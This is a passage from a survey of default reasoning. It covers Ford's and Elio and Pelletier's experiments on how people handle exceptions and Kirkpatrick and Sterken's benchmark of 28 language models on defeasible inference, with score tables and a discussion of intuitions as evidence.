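Conflicting rules produced much less agreement. Ford points out that the Tweety example is a poor test of reasoning, since people already know that penguins don't fly. In problems of the same form about unfamiliar things, only 7 of 19 students in one study and 2 of 12 in another gave the answer that specificity requires. Some refused to draw a conclusion. Others counted the arguments on each side, preferred whichever argument contained the word "all", or sided with the larger class.

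Those who reasoned well did not mention specificity either. Instead they relied on the point, mentioned earlier, that a chain's strength depends on where its exceptions fall. Ford tested this separately with questions like these:

- All of Jim's friends are Tom's friends, and Tom's friends are usually Fred's friends. Could it be that none of Jim's friends are Fred's? (Yes, because Jim's friends may all be exceptions.)
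- Mary's friends are usually Ann's friends, and all of Ann's friends are Sue's friends. Could it be that none of Mary's friends are Sue's? (No.)

Four of 17 undergraduates answered both questions correctly, as did 7 of 10 postgraduates and academics. Those who did also tended to give the expected answer to problems like Tweety's. The argument that Tweety flies has the same form as the first question, a strict link followed by one with exceptions, so it is weaker than the direct rule about penguins.

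The penguin problem can't show which principle someone uses, because specificity, Ford's notion of strength and conditional probability all give the same answer. To tell them apart, suppose that all As are Bs, that Bs are usually Cs, that Ds are usually not Cs, and that something is both an A and a D. Neither class contains the other, so specificity doesn't settle whether the thing is a C, and the premises allow any probability that it is. People who understand strength favour "not a C", because the argument for C has the weaker form. *Human nonmonotonic reasoning* (Ford, 2005) cites this as a reason to think that specificity is "not paramount". This is good evidence about how these people compare arguments, but a weaker guide to the truth, since the rule about Ds may fail for exactly those Ds that are also As.

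### Exceptions that spread

Lifschitz's benchmark problems, some of which Tammet used to test GK, specify which conclusions a default logic ought to reach. In one, heavy blocks are normally on the table, blocks A and B are heavy, and A is not on the table. The intended conclusion is that B is on the table. In *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems* (1993), Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier studied how far people follow these prescriptions.

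According to Ford, people who know that one object is an exception are more likely to conclude that a similar object is one too. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) report in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* that people also often resist applying a default to an individual that violates a different default. System Z gives the same result in the drowning problem, where it does not conclude that penguins have wings because they violate the default that birds fly.

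Probability offers a natural explanation of both findings, since one exception can be evidence of a cause that produces others. But a default logician can get the same answers by adding the rule that things similar to an exception are normally exceptions too. The findings show that some benchmark answers are less obvious to other people than to the researchers who wrote them.

### Language models from 2023 and 2024

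In August 2025 Kirkpatrick and Sterken published a test of 28 language models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama. The latest dated version is from August 2024. The test covered 20 patterns of inference, with 20 examples of each and matching versions about invented kinds such as "zarpies". In a typical question, the models answered yes or no to whether one can defeasibly infer "Mary isn't an adult" from "Adults have driving licenses" and "Mary doesn't have a driving license". The answer key came from expert judgements in the literature.

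The table gives some scores on the 15 patterns (counting one variant) that Kirkpatrick and Sterken considered uncontroversial. The prompts gave the models the question alone, the question after several worked examples, or the question with an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Question alone | With examples | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | 89.7% | 88.9% |
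| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | 95.5% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 89.0% | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Phi-2 | 80.1% | 83.6% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 78.1% | 77.1% | 36.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 48.0% | 61.5% | 46.5% |

Kirkpatrick and Sterken treat 50% as the score for guessing, but the correct answer is "yes" in 12 of the 15 patterns. If the patterns count equally, a model that always answers "yes" scores 80%, so the middling scores in the table may not reflect any reasoning. The best scores are too high to be explained this way. The Nixon example, where the correct answer is "no", is a harder test. The Claude models scored above 80% on it, while scores in the GPT-4 family ranged from below 50% to 100%.

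Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested whether models understand that defaults have exceptions. They changed the question to "does it deductively follow?", and then also changed "cats are cute" to "all cats are cute". The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over all 28 models.

| Pattern | Defeasibly, from the default | Deductively, from the default | Deductively, from "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
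| Applying a default | 80.5% | 25.1% | 74.8% |
| Applying it backwards (Mary) | 80.3% | 34.5% | 69.3% |
| Ignoring an irrelevant fact | 75.8% | 31.2% | 67.7% |
| Ignoring an irrelevant default | 73.0% | 30.1% | 65.4% |
| Another individual may be an exception | 62.1% | 56.9% | 38.3% |
| The same as the next row, plus an irrelevant fact | 60.6% | 55.0% | 31.5% |
| Another individual is an exception | 59.2% | 61.2% | 29.9% |
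| The individual itself is an exception | 87.0% | 90.2% | 7.0% |

In the first row, the correct answers are "yes", "no" and "yes". The models said "yes" about 75% to 80% of the time in all three versions, so neither "deductively" nor "all" made much difference. The very low figures in the last column are less of a problem, because the premises contradict each other if all cats are cute and Chuck is a cat that isn't cute. Rejecting the conclusion is then somewhat reasonable, even though classical logic allows it.

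Models that had initially scored above 75% lost an average of 11 points when they reasoned step by step, though both versions of GPT-4o improved. From a sample of wrong answers, Kirkpatrick and Sterken identified four kinds of error: treating a default as a universal rule, demanding deductive proof, relying too much on frequencies, and reaching a conclusion that contradicts the preceding steps. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was told that hummingbirds drink nectar and that Frank, a hummingbird, doesn't. It said that Henry, another hummingbird, was likely to drink nectar, but then answered "no". The answer key marks "no" as wrong, but Elio and Pelletier's participants were also less willing to apply a default to one individual when they knew another was an exception.

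Models gave very similar answers about real and invented kinds, so they were responding to the form of the argument and not just recalling facts about birds. They were also sensitive to wording. When one question was reworded to use an ordinary "if" sentence and ask what it was "reasonable to conclude", a model's score on it no longer predicted its score on the original version.

These figures are for models more than two years old. Scores rose with the models' general quality, as measured by users' votes in a public comparison, which suggests that newer models would do better. A newer benchmark, *DERELAB* (2026), combines defeasible reasoning with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Another, *ArgGYM* (2026), generates its problems automatically and checks the answers with ASPIC+, a formal system that determines which arguments survive attack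 by others. This removes disputes about marking, but a high score means that a model reaches the same conclusions as ASPIC+, and someone who prefers a different logic may reject those conclusions.

### Intuitions as evidence

Pelletier and Elio concluded from the lack of an agreed standard that the correct answers in default reasoning are simply those that ordinary people give. Deductive logic has a test of correctness that is independent of what people think, but in their view default reasoning has none. Ford objects that some of those answers rest on demonstrable mistakes, which would still be mistakes if most people made them. For example, people prefer the argument "As are usually Bs, and all Bs are Cs" to "As are usually Cs" because the first contains "all", although it is no stronger.

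Ford's objection seems right, and it also applies to experts. A survey can refute the claim that everybody would draw a certain conclusion, which logicians who appeal to common sense should take seriously, but it can't show that the conclusion is rational. Language models add little independent support, because their training text may include the logicians' own examples, a possibility Kirkpatrick and Sterken could not rule out.

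One can judge defaults that describe the world by how often their conclusions are true. This requires real populations with known frequencies, so it can't be done with invented categories such as zillos. Accuracy alone is not enough to judge a default like the presumption of innocence.
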